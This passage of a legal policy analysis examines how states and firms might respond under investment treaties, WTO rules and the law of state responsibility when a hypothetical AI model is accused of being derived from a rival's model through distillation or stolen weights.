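Scher and colleagues would use challenge inspections mainly to find hidden chips. They would also search for these chips using supply-chain records, power-consumption monitoring and intelligence work. Article X sets out the inspection procedure, which requires the council's consensus.

Under the version that MIRI put online in September 2025, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The organization selects inspectors from lists prepared in advance, and both the accusing and inspected states must approve its choices. A state can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change this limit.

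A day's notice gives the firm little time to move thousands of chips out of a building, but enough to send M2 over a 10-gigabit link 54 times. To cover model weights, Article X would need an immediate duty to preserve files, a limit on outgoing traffic and a register of fingerprints. It would also need a sealed test, because inspectors trained to count chips have no reason to handle model weights.

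### Espionage and abusive requests

Governments have long worried that foreign inspectors will spy. In 1984 the United States proposed chemical weapons inspections "anywhere, anytime" with no right of refusal, but by 1991 it was seeking more protection for its own secret sites. Its 1998 law on the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. If a government similarly barred model weights from leaving its territory, the organization would have to bring a sealed machine to that country instead of examining the weights in a neutral one.

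The worry has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. A sealed test would limit what inspectors learned about M2, but inspectors who visited the firm might still see how it organised its chips or notice an unreleased model. Inspectors should therefore not visit if the firm can deliver the registered files to the test facility.

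A state might also request inspections to disrupt a competitor. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids unfounded requests, and its Executive Council reviews afterwards whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the Council considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. The convention's managed access rules also limit the disruption, since inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable.

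The power to block a request is a weaker protection. On an AI council of nine members, a three-quarters majority would be seven. With the accuser and the accused excluded, all seven remaining members would have to agree within 12 hours that the request was abusive. The drafters could lower the threshold, but that would make it easier for State B's allies to protect the firm.

For M2, the sealed test also guards against abusive requests, because State A would have to deliver M1 to the same machine and risk exposing its own secret. State A would be unlikely to do that just to inconvenience a competitor. The organization should also require specific evidence, such as account records, before it accepts a request.

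## Investor claims against bans on models said to be derived

If State A bans M2, the firm that built it may be able to sue State A without waiting for State B to bring a WTO case. Thousands of investment treaties, most of them between two countries, let an investor from one country claim compensation from the other's government. Three arbitrators usually hear the claim, and each side picks one. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. The arbitrators can order State A to pay compensation, but they rarely tell a government to withdraw a measure.

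### Which developers have a treaty

The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but never finished it, so Moonshot could not bring a treaty claim directly against an American ban on Kimi K3. American allies are more exposed. Gáspár-Szilágyi's *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost* counts 26 EU member states that have investment treaties with China, and Canada has one too. The most likely defendant is therefore one of these countries, if it bans M2 because Washington says the model's developer distilled an American model.

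Some of China's older investment treaties let investors arbitrate very few kinds of dispute. Its 1986 treaty with Britain covers only disputes over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. In Tza Yap Shum v. Peru (2009), a tribunal read a similar clause as also letting it decide whether an expropriation had happened, but a tribunal in a 2017 case against Mongolia read such a clause more narrowly. Under either reading, M2's developer could not arbitrate a claim of unfair treatment or discrimination.

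The developer might try to borrow a broader clause from another treaty. Most investment treaties have a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment no worse than investors from any other country receive. According to Mondaq's *MFN Clauses Can Be Used To Import Dispute Resolution Clauses*, the Swedish Supreme Court held in June 2026 that such a clause can in principle provide a state's consent to arbitrate in a different forum, depending on the treaty. Arbitral tribunals have long disagreed about this.

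A Chinese developer could also invest through a subsidiary in a third country. The US trade agreement with Singapore, for example, allows investor claims but lets the US government deny protection to a company that outsiders control and that does no substantial business in Singapore. The developer would have to set up the subsidiary before it could foresee the dispute. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes. A tribunal dismissed the resulting claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights.

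### Whether a download is an investment

The closest case to a ban on M2 is Huawei v. Sweden. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator, citing national security, barred bidders for 5G frequencies from using Huawei equipment in their 5G networks and told them to remove existing Huawei equipment by 2025. Huawei filed its claim in January 2022. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a page from the UN trade body's database of investment cases, puts the amount claimed at 5.2 billion kronor, or about $569 million.

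China's treaty with Sweden protects "every kind of asset invested by investors" of one country in the other's territory. Huawei listed as its investments its shares in a Swedish subsidiary, the subsidiary's contracts with network operators and the intellectual property it had brought to Sweden. Sweden objected that Huawei held the shares through a Dutch company and had no right to a place in Swedish 5G networks. Sweden asked the tribunal to decide these objections first.

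The tribunal refused and gave its reasons in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). It saw nothing in the treaty's plain text that limited protection to a particular ownership structure, and it expected the objection about 5G rights to overlap with the main dispute. It did not decide whether either objection was correct.

The treaty also requires a Chinese investor to have its government's authorization to invest. Huawei had a 2004 approval from the Shenzhen authorities that covered 3G and "wireless technologies", and the tribunal thought this seemed to include 5G. If a developer had never sought its government's permission to invest abroad, its claim could fail under such a clause even if it had a large business in the banning state.

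Many developers have no such business. Suppose the firm posts M2's weights on a public website and has no staff, servers or contracts in State A. It does not own the copies on users' computers, and it has put no money into State A's economy. It could claim copyright in M2, since investment treaties often list copyrights among protected assets. But the law is unsettled on whether weights qualify for copyright, and a ban on using M2 would not take the copyright away.

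Tribunals also distinguish investment from ordinary trade. The ICSID Convention covers only disputes over an "investment", and many tribunals look for a contribution of money or other resources that lasts for some time and carries risk. In Apotex v. United States (2013), a case under NAFTA, a Canadian drug maker complained about how American authorities had treated its applications to sell generic drugs. The tribunal held that Apotex was an exporter and that its applications were not investments in the United States. A firm that only offers downloads has even less connection to State A than Apotex had to the United States.

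In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data. The companies behind the service had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Those statements would make a claim against Italy harder, because the companies could hardly argue before a tribunal that they had an investment there.

| What the firm has in State A | Is it a protected investment? |
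|---|---|
| Free downloads only | Probably not |
| Customers who pay for access to servers abroad | Probably not, because this looks like trade |
| A licence to a local company for several years, with royalties | Arguable |
| A subsidiary with staff, contracts or servers | Probably, though the ban must harm that business |

The condition in the last row corresponds to Sweden's objection about 5G. If the firm's subsidiary only sells phones, the firm's shares in it are an investment, but a ban on M2 may not have harmed that investment.

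### Investments made through fraud

Many treaties protect only investments that comply with the host state's law, and some tribunals apply this condition even where the treaty does not mention it. In Inceysa v. El Salvador (2006), the tribunal declined jurisdiction because a Spanish company had won its contract for vehicle inspection stations by submitting false financial information and misrepresenting its experience. State A would argue that a firm that built M2 through thousands of false accounts deserves no protection either.

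But Inceysa lied to obtain its investment, whereas M2's developer allegedly lied to build its product. In Hamester v. Ghana (2010), the tribunal held that illegality at the start of an investment can defeat jurisdiction, while illegality in running it goes to the merits. If the firm lawfully opened a subsidiary in State A in 2024 and distilled M1 in 2026, a tribunal would probably hear the case. State A would have a stronger objection to jurisdiction if the firm had obtained something there by deception, such as a contract in which it assured a customer that it had not trained M2 on a competitor's outputs.

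An ally that banned M2 on Washington's word would have another difficulty, because the condition concerns the law of the state that hosts the investment. False accounts on American servers may have broken American law, but the Netherlands, for instance, would have to identify a Dutch rule that the firm broke.

This defence also requires the strongest evidence of derivation, because fraud is a serious charge.

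### Unfair treatment

*National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a 2026 note on investor-state disputes by the law firm White & Case, identifies fair and equitable treatment as one of the main protections for AI companies. The standard protects investors against arbitrary, disproportionate or opaque measures, and the firm thinks it may be especially relevant when a government restricts an AI system without public justification.

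M2's developer would not have a claim merely because State A had no rule on derivatives when the developer invested. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, an analysis of the Dutch intervention in the chipmaker Nexperia, notes that tribunals allow governments an "acceptable margin of change" in their rules. Even a breach of domestic law does not support a claim unless the government blatantly disregarded the law or acted in bad faith. The developer's best claim would be about procedure, for example if State A banned M2 without showing the developer any evidence or letting it reply.

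Global Telecom v. Canada shows how hard it is to win such a case when the government cites security. Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, invested in a Canadian mobile operator while Canada was trying to increase competition. Citing national security, Canada later used its foreign-investment law to stop the company from converting its non-voting shares into voting ones. Global Telecom claimed $1.8 billion, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Global Telecom Holdings S.A.E. v. Government of Canada*.

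In March 2020, the tribunal rejected the claims it considered on the merits and found that it had no jurisdiction over the discrimination claim, as IISD's *All claims dismissed in telecommunications case against Canada* (2020) reported. White & Case wrote that the tribunal gave "significant deference" to Canada's security decision. Both sides then asked a review committee to annul parts of the award, and both failed, according to IAReporter's *Global Telecom Holding v. Canada award withstands annulment bids by both parties*. M2's developer could cite the finding, which the committee left in place, that the tribunal could review Canada's security process.

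### Discrimination and expropriation

A discrimination claim compares the foreign firm with local firms in similar circumstances. As in a WTO case, State A would have to explain why it banned M2 but tolerated a local model trained on another company's answers. Its explanation would be more convincing if officials had examined both models in the same way. Investors in Coupang, an American online retailer, have threatened a similar claim against South Korea. They say the country treated Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly after a data breach than it treated comparable Korean and Chinese companies.

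Expropriation is harder to show. It is direct if State A seizes the firm's servers, and indirect if a measure leaves the firm owning its property but substantially deprives it of the use or control of that property. A ban on M2 might meet the test for indirect expropriation if the local subsidiary sold nothing else, but probably would not if the subsidiary could sell the firm's other models. State A could also rely on Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016), in which a tribunal treated restrictions on cigarette packaging as a legitimate use of the state's power to protect public health, so Uruguay owed no compensation.

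### How much evidence of derivation State A would need

The evidence State A needs depends on why it banned M2.

| Reason for the ban | Main evidence | Does derivation matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm unlawfully derived M2 from M1 | Account records, a lineage test and the firm's reply | Yes |
| M2 sends users' data abroad | How the service stores and shares data | No |
| M2 can help attack critical software | Tests of M2's abilities | Only as support, if M1 has the same abilities |

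If a state banned M2 as a derivative, the tribunal would probably ask whether officials had reasonable grounds for believing that it was one at the time of the ban. This is easier to show than that M2 is a derivative. A lineage test with a known error rate would help the state's case, as would a written decision that answered the firm's objections. An ally that had relied on American intelligence it could not disclose might have little to offer as evidence except the US government's public statements.

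Evidence that State A obtained later could still reduce what it owed. In Occidental v. Ecuador (2012), the tribunal cut the oil company's damages by 25 percent because the company's own breach had contributed to its loss. If State A banned M2 hastily but a weight comparison then showed that the firm had used stolen weights, State A could ask for a much larger reduction.

### Bans on government devices

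In 2025 Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices, and the Czech Republic barred it from public administration. A government that does this is choosing its own software. The developer normally has no right to the government's business and can still sell to everyone else, so it would have trouble showing expropriation. Many treaties also exclude government purchasing from their rules on discrimination.

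A general ban interferes with contracts between the developer and private customers, which makes a claim more plausible and the possible damages much larger. Sweden's measure was in between, because it restricted what private companies could buy, but only for mobile networks. The customers may have their own claims under domestic law. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reported that a Copenhagen court awarded damages to the operator TDC NET because the state had made it remove more Huawei equipment than regulation required.

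A ban on M2 that covers only government devices is easiest to defend as a measure against espionage, since those devices hold the data State A most wants to protect. It makes less sense as a response to copying, because if M2 is unlawful due to how the firm built it, it is equally unlawful on private devices. A tribunal might therefore doubt a government that imposed such a ban and later defended it by arguing that M2 was derived from a controlled model.

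### Security exceptions in investment treaties

Some investment treaties contain a security exception, but the wording varies more than in the WTO agreements. Two tribunals hearing claims against India reached different results on the same facts. In 2005 Antrix, a company wholly owned by the Indian government, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, an Indian start-up with foreign investors. India's Cabinet Committee on Security had the agreement annulled in 2011, citing the needs of the armed forces and other public uses.

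The Mauritian investors sued under their country's treaty with India, which allows measures "directed to" the protection of essential security interests. In 2016 the tribunal attributed 60 percent of the decision to those interests and 40 percent to other purposes. It therefore held India liable for up to 40 percent of the value of the investment, according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach*.

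Deutsche Telekom sued under Germany's treaty with India, which allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security interests. In 2017 the tribunal rejected India's security defence entirely. It accepted that the annulment was a restriction but doubted the security motive. IISD reports that the tribunal found no sign that the committee had allocated the spectrum to the military when taking it back.

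India eventually owed the Mauritian investors about $111 million and Deutsche Telekom about $93 million, before interest. In 2022 India's Supreme Court upheld the liquidation of Devas, finding that its founders had set it up for fraud. India tried to use this finding against Deutsche Telekom's award, but Swiss judges declined to reopen the case in 2023, and Singapore's highest court let enforcement continue that December. If State A believes that M2 is the product of fraud, it should make that argument during the arbitration.

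M2's developer could recover different amounts under the two awards. Suppose its business in State A was worth $100 million, and State A banned M2 partly because the service exposed government data and partly to punish copying. If a tribunal gave the data exposure 60 percent of the weight, as in the Mauritian case, State A would owe up to $40 million. Under the stricter German wording, State A might owe the full $100 million if a narrower ban could have protected the data.

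China's treaty with the Netherlands has no security exception, so the Dutch government would have to rely on necessity, a defence in customary law for a state whose act was the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril". The loss of a company's trade secrets would rarely meet that test. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might meet it, if nothing short of a ban would reduce the danger.

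### Wingtech and other recent claims

The Huawei case was unresolved at the last public report, and no award appears to have become public by early December 2026. The tribunal held its hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024), and submissions on costs were due in June 2025. If a case brought by M2's developer took that long, an award, unlike a WTO ruling, could still compensate the developer for past losses.

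The Nexperia dispute involves more money and a claim that a company moved technology improperly. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It cited the risk that know-how and production capacity would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court separately removed Wingtech's control of the company in October. The government suspended its order on 19 November but did not revoke it, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

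Wingtech announced in 2026 that it would begin arbitration under the China–Netherlands treaty and seek more than $8 billion, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). Legal experts cited in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* were sceptical that it would get the full amount. Wingtech would have to separate the losses the minister caused from those that followed the court's decision. Wolters Kluwer also doubted the expropriation claim, because the government had not yet used its power to block any decision.

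Each side has also sued in its home courts. Wingtech sued in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for about $2 billion, and a Dutch court granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). M1's developer could likewise sue M2's developer at home during the arbitration, and the court and the tribunal might reach different conclusions about derivation.

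Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, has threatened to bring a claim against Canada, which ordered it to close its Canadian operations in June 2025. Canada issued the order under the same foreign-investment law that was involved in Global Telecom, and its treaty with China excludes some decisions under that law from arbitration. White & Case's survey of recent technology disputes includes no claim over a ban on DeepSeek, Kimi or TikTok.

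### Do these claims deter regulation or test the accusation?

Critics of investor claims argue that governments will avoid justified bans for fear of the cost. Their best-known example is New Zealand, which said in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's tobacco packaging law before putting its own into force. A government deciding whether to ban M2 might hesitate for the same reason, especially a small one that had to rely on another country's intelligence. Investors who win can also pursue a state abroad. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use state immunity to stop the registration of ICSID awards in England, although Mondaq's *State Immunity And ICSID Awards* notes that state assets are still immune from seizure.

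The technology disputes provide less support for this argument. Huawei threatened claims against most of the European governments that restricted it, but Poland still acted against it in 2025, more than three years after the company sued Sweden. The Dutch government did suspend its order on Nexperia, but Chinese export restrictions had already begun to disrupt European car production, which probably mattered more than the prospect of arbitration.

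Supporters can reply that arbitration may be the only neutral test an accused developer can start by itself. The Entity List process includes no hearing, and the WTO and the International Court of Justice hear only states. An arbitral tribunal could appoint a technical expert and ask both sides for documents. The developer would have to disclose its training records to convince the tribunal that M2 was original, and State A would have to explain its accusation in order to rely on it.

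However, the tribunal might never decide whether M2 was derived from M1. It could dismiss the case because downloads are not an investment, defer to State A's view of its security, or order State A to compensate the firm for an unfair procedure. And because only the developer can bring the claim, a developer that did copy M1 would have good reason to accept the ban and keep its records closed.

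## Remedies for an unlawful derivative

An investment tribunal usually awards only money, but a state that wins a claim against another state can also ask for an end to the use of M2. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out the basic rule in 1928, when it held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The case concerned Poland's 1922 takeover of a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, from two German companies.

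The 2001 articles on state responsibility, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), list what a responsible state owes:

- cessation, which means ending the wrongful act if it is still going on
- assurances or guarantees that it will not happen again, if the circumstances call for them
- restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the act
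- compensation for financial damage that restitution does not repair
- satisfaction, such as an apology, for injury that money cannot measure

State B's duties depend on its own breach, which may be narrower than what the firm did. If a state laboratory fine-tuned stolen weights, State B must stop the laboratory and undo its work. If State B's courts refused to hear M1's developer, in breach of TRIPS, State B must give the developer an effective hearing, and those courts may then decide what happens to M2.

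If State B only failed to stop a private firm, State A needs to show that intervention would have made a difference. Albania could have warned the British ships about the mines in the Corfu Channel, and the Court ordered it to pay Britain's full claim of £843,947 even though it had not laid them. In the Bosnia case, the Court could not conclude that Serbia would have prevented the Srebrenica genocide if it had tried, so it awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure. State A would have a better claim over a distillation campaign that continued for months after State A complained than over a theft completed in an afternoon.

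### Stopping and undoing the derivation

The table assumes that State B is responsible for the firm's conduct.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation through false accounts | Merge with a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation | Stop using M1's weights | Stop collecting answers and training on them | Stop using M1's weights |
| Restitution while M2 is private | Delete M1, M2 and any later models made from them | Delete the answers and return to a version of M2 from before their use | Delete M2 and return to the firm's own version of M0 |
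| Restitution once M2 is public | Delete the firm's copies and stop distributing M2 | Same | Same |
| Main loss left to compensate | The value of M1's secrecy | Sales that M1's developer lost to M2 | Only the harm that M2 added to the leak |

Cessation applies only to a continuing breach. State B could argue that the theft of M1 ended when the copying did, and that M2 is merely a result of that theft. This argument would fail if the rule also forbade using stolen weights, so a treaty should ban both copying and use. If the breach is continuing, State B must end it, however valuable M2 is to the firm.

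State B does not owe restitution if restitution is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. A firm that fine-tuned stolen weights would find it hard to rely on the second exception, because its own contribution, the change Δ, is normally useless without M1, so letting the firm keep its work would mean letting it keep M1.

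A firm that distilled M1 has a better argument. Suppose it used M1's answers only in the last 1 percent of M2's training. It could return to the version it saved just before that stage and redo the 1 percent with lawful data. Repeating all the training would cost about 100 times as much, so a tribunal would probably accept the partial retraining. If the firm had mixed M1's answers into the data from the start, it would have no clean version to return to, and the tribunal would have to choose between deletion and compensation.

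In the merge case, deleting the leaked copy of M1 may not be enough. Anyone who has both M2 and the firm's earlier version of the model, w′, can recover M1, apart from rounding errors:

w₁ = (w₂ − (1 − λ)w′) / λ.

The firm should therefore delete M2 even if M1 made up only a tenth of the average. Deletion matters most if M1's developer has had the leaked copies taken down.

If M2's weights are already public, impossibility excuses State B only from recalling other people's copies. State B must still ensure that the firm deletes its own copies and closes its paid service. A tribunal would also have to consider users who downloaded M2 in good faith. In a 1933 case over forests that Bulgaria had taken, an arbitrator refused to order their return to the Greek claimants, partly because other people had since acquired rights in them.

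### US orders to delete models

The United States has a domestic precedent for deletion. In January 2021 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The lawyers Millar and Marshall write that the company allegedly combined users' photos with millions from public sources to develop face recognition services, which it sold to businesses.

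Everalbum had to delete the photos, the facial data it had extracted without consent and the models it had built with them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company would "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. He added that earlier settlements had let violators keep algorithms that got much of their value from improperly obtained data.

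Two later settlements followed the same approach. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy models built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the images and any models developed from them. It also had to tell third parties to delete them, which would be a useful requirement if M2's developer has licensed its model to other companies.

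The Everalbum and Kurbo orders covered models the companies had developed even partly from the unlawful data. A similar rule would require the firm to delete M2 no matter how little of its ability came from M1. This rule would be stricter than the law on restitution, which would take the burden of deletion into account.

All three companies settled, so no court decided in these cases whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that objected. The orders also protected consumers, not the owner of another model. The FTC had authority over the companies, but State A has no such authority over a developer in State B. State A could ask State B to give its courts the power to order deletion, and M1's developer could then sue there.

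### Three ways to price one distillation campaign

Compensation covers financial loss, including lost profits if the claimant can prove them. State A can claim its developer's losses, but normally only after the developer has sought a remedy in State B's courts.

Suppose State B is responsible for a distillation campaign of 16 million exchanges, the number Anthropic counted in February. Just Security gives a reported training cost of about $6 million for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The example uses that as M2's training cost. The other figures are assumptions:

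- an exchange costs 5 cents at M1's list price
- training a model as good as M2 without M1's answers would cost $100 million
- M1 earns $5 billion a year in revenue, and M2 takes 10 percent of it for two years
- 60 percent of the lost revenue would have been profit

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the queries | 16 million × $0.05 | $0.8 million |
| Training cost avoided | $100 million − $6 million | $94 million |
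| Profits lost | $5 billion × 10% × 2 × 60% | $600 million |

The largest figure is 750 times the smallest. Even $0.8 million may be too much under the first measure, because the firm probably paid for most of its queries. The developer objects to what the firm did with the answers, which the list price does not cover.

The training cost that the firm avoided measures its gain, but compensation under international law is based on the claimant's loss. A tribunal might still use the avoided cost to estimate what the firm would have paid for a licence. In the United States, a jury awarded the software company TriZetto about $285 million for development costs that its competitor Syntel had avoided by taking trade secrets. A federal appeals court struck out that award in 2023 because TriZetto still had its secrets, a court had barred Syntel from using them, and the lost profits were only about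 $8.5 million.

Lost profits fit the international rule best, but State A can claim only those that M1's answers caused. M2 might have taken some customers without them. If s is the share of the lost sales that resulted from distillation, the compensation is

$600 million × s,

which gives $60 million if s is 10 percent and $300 million if it is 50 percent. An expert with the firm's data could train small models with and without M1's answers and compare them, although the difference might not be the same for a model as large as M2.

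Tribunals also want evidence that the profits were likely. In Asian Agricultural Products v. Sri Lanka (1990), a tribunal refused to award future profits for a new shrimp farm because the farm had no record of earnings. M1's developer would be in a similar position if the firm released M2 before M1 had been on sale for long.

For stolen weights, a tribunal could instead compare M1's market value before and after the theft. The developer keeps M1, so the loss is less than M1's full value unless the weights become public. Compensation also covers reasonable spending to limit the damage, such as the cost of finding and closing false accounts. But if M1's developer found the accounts in May and left them open until July, State B could object to paying for losses the developer could have avoided.

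### When nobody can calculate the loss

The International Court of Justice had to value damage with very poor evidence in Congo v. Uganda. In 2005 it held Uganda responsible for unlawful acts in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, including killing and looting, but the two governments never agreed on compensation. Congo then claimed more than $11 billion. In February 2022 the Court awarded less than a thirtieth of that, according to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages*.

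The Court divided the $325 million into $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. It called these amounts "global sums", meaning that it set each as a whole instead of adding up individual losses. The extent of the harm was very uncertain. According to the headnotes to the International Court of Justice's *Armed activities* (2022), the number of people displaced in the Ituri region appeared to be between 100,000 and 500,000, and the evidence of property damage there did not allow even an approximate estimate.

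A court could similarly award a global sum for M2 if it were sure that M1's answers had caused some loss but could not determine s. State A should not expect the court to choose the middle of its range. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* noted that the judgment raised new questions about evidence. If a court does not explain each figure, both sides have little basis for predicting the next award.

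The Court rejected Congo's claim for damage to its economy as a whole because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct. The United States would face the same objection if it sought compensation for a smaller lead over China in AI. It would do better to claim a particular developer's lost sales.

The Court also allowed Uganda to pay in five annual instalments of $65 million from 2022 to 2026, with 6 percent interest on late payments, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in DRC case*.

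### Apologies and promises

Some breaches cause no loss that State A can measure in money. If State B's intelligence service copied M1 but never used it, State A might have to accept satisfaction as its only remedy. A tribunal can publicly declare that State B broke the law, and State B can apologise or discipline those responsible. State A may not demand anything humiliating or out of proportion to the injury.

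The Rainbow Warrior arbitration between New Zealand and France is a useful example. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship in Auckland in 1985. France agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. In 1990 the tribunal refused to order their return because the three years were over. It declared that France had broken its obligations and recommended that France put $2 million into a fund to promote friendship between the two countries.

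State A may benefit more from promises about State B's future conduct. In the LaGrand case, the International Court of Justice accepted an American programme to teach officials their duties towards arrested foreigners as a sufficient general assurance. State B could likewise promise to require its developers to record the sources of their training data. A court would probably let State B decide the details.

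### WTO remedies and Antigua's award

A member that loses a WTO case has a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months, to change the measure that broke the rules. If it fails, the two governments can negotiate compensation, typically better market access. If they reach no agreement, the winner can ask permission to retaliate by suspending obligations of equivalent value. M1's developer would receive no damages, and the firm could keep M2 unless State B's new law also covered existing models.

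After Antigua and Barbuda won *US – Gambling*, the online betting case, it asked for permission to retaliate against the United States by $3.4 billion a year. The USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) put the right figure at no more than $0.5 million and noted that Antigua's request was nearly four times its gross domestic product.

In *United States* (2007), the WTO arbitrators set the level at $21 million a year. Most of the difference came from the majority's assumption that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, which excluded Antigua's losses from other kinds of gambling. In a dispute over M2, the amount could similarly depend on whether arbitrators assumed that State B would have banned M2 altogether or only required a version trained without M1's answers.

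Antigua could suspend few of its obligations on trade in services without hurting itself, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). The arbitrators therefore let it retaliate against American intellectual property. Antigua requested formal permission in December 2012, five years after the award, according to Raja's *Antigua and Barbuda requests sanctions in US gambling dispute* (2012). It received permission the next month but had not used it by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). By 2017 Antigua put its losses at more than $200 million, roughly ten years of losses at the arbitrators' rate, and said the United States had offered about $2 million (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). The two countries do not appear to have settled since.

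This kind of retaliation could be awkward for American AI companies. If China won a case over US restrictions and received similar permission, it might suspend protection for American trade secrets up to the authorised value. But China would first have to show that ordinary retaliation against American goods or services was impracticable or ineffective, which would be harder for a large importer than for Antigua. The United States could also prevent authorisation by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

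### When State A may take countermeasures

Outside the WTO, State A may be able to put pressure on State B without anyone's permission. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because it responds to an earlier wrong. The 2001 articles set these main conditions:

- State B has committed an internationally wrongful act that injured State A
- State A suspends obligations that it owes to State B, and does so to make State B comply, not to punish it
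- State A has called on State B to comply, given notice of the countermeasure and offered to negotiate
- the measure is proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible
- it does not involve force or violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats

If State A urgently needs to protect its rights, it can act without notice, for example by freezing assets before State B moves them. It must end the measure once State B has complied. It must also suspend the measure if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions, provided State B cooperates in good faith.

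The American warning in Chengdu would probably not satisfy the notice requirements by itself. Reuters's account mentions no demand for reparation and no planned countermeasure. The United States would need to tell China which conduct breached which obligation and what China should do about it.

Proportionality depends on more than money. In 1978, arbitrators considered a dispute that began when France stopped Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering an end to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and found the response not clearly disproportionate. State A could therefore argue that $0.8 million in queries understates the seriousness of a state-run campaign of fraud.

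The International Court of Justice was stricter in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint project, and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river to complete its part. The Court held the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. It ruled that each side owed the other compensation.

### Sanctions on a private developer

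State A does not need to meet these conditions if its sanction breaches no obligation. No general rule requires a state to sell chips to another state's companies, so a refusal may be unfriendly but lawful. Much of the effect of an Entity List designation falls into this category, unless WTO rules or another treaty guarantee the trade.

Where a sanction on a firm breaches an obligation to State B, State A can justify it as a countermeasure only if State B is responsible for a breach of its own. The firm's misconduct alone is not enough, although a countermeasure aimed at State B may incidentally bankrupt a company. Just Security argues for sanctions "to change conduct, not simply punish it", which is close to the purpose of a countermeasure, but the aim is to change the laboratories' conduct rather than China's. If Washington needed to rely on countermeasures, it would have to add a demand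 that China could satisfy, such as investigating named accounts.

The last phase of the Just Security plan would also target foreign cloud providers and operators of overseas data centres that support the laboratories. A wrongful act by China would not excuse a US breach of a treaty with Malaysia. The United States would need a separate justification for each third country whose rights it infringed.

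Investors may also have their own rights. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with certain sweeteners and later defended the tax as a response to American breaches of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, over sugar. American companies brought three investment claims and won all of them. Two tribunals held that a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a breach of investors' rights. The third accepted that it might, but found that Mexico's tax did not meet the conditions. Under the two tribunals' reasoning, an ally that froze a Chinese developer's local business could lose a claim by the developer even if China had broken the law.

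### If the accusation was wrong

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If M2 turns out not to be a derivative, State A has committed a wrongful act even if it honestly believed its evidence. The same is true if the firm did distil M1 but State B was not responsible for any breach. In the earlier example, there was only about a 25 percent chance that derivation, unlawful access and state involvement were all true, so a countermeasure would have had about a 75 percent chance of being unlawful.

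The consequences depend on which measure State A chose.

| Measure | Does State A need the countermeasures defence? | If State A was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to export chips where no treaty protects the trade | No | State B has no international claim |
| Banning M2 in breach of WTO rules | The defence does not replace WTO authorisation | State A must lift the ban but usually pays nothing for past losses |
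| Freezing State B's assets or those of the firm | Yes, if a treaty or customary rule protects them | State A must release the assets and compensate for the loss |
| Deleting M2 by hacking into the firm's servers | Yes, at least for states that regard this as a breach of sovereignty | State A must help restore M2 or pay for it |

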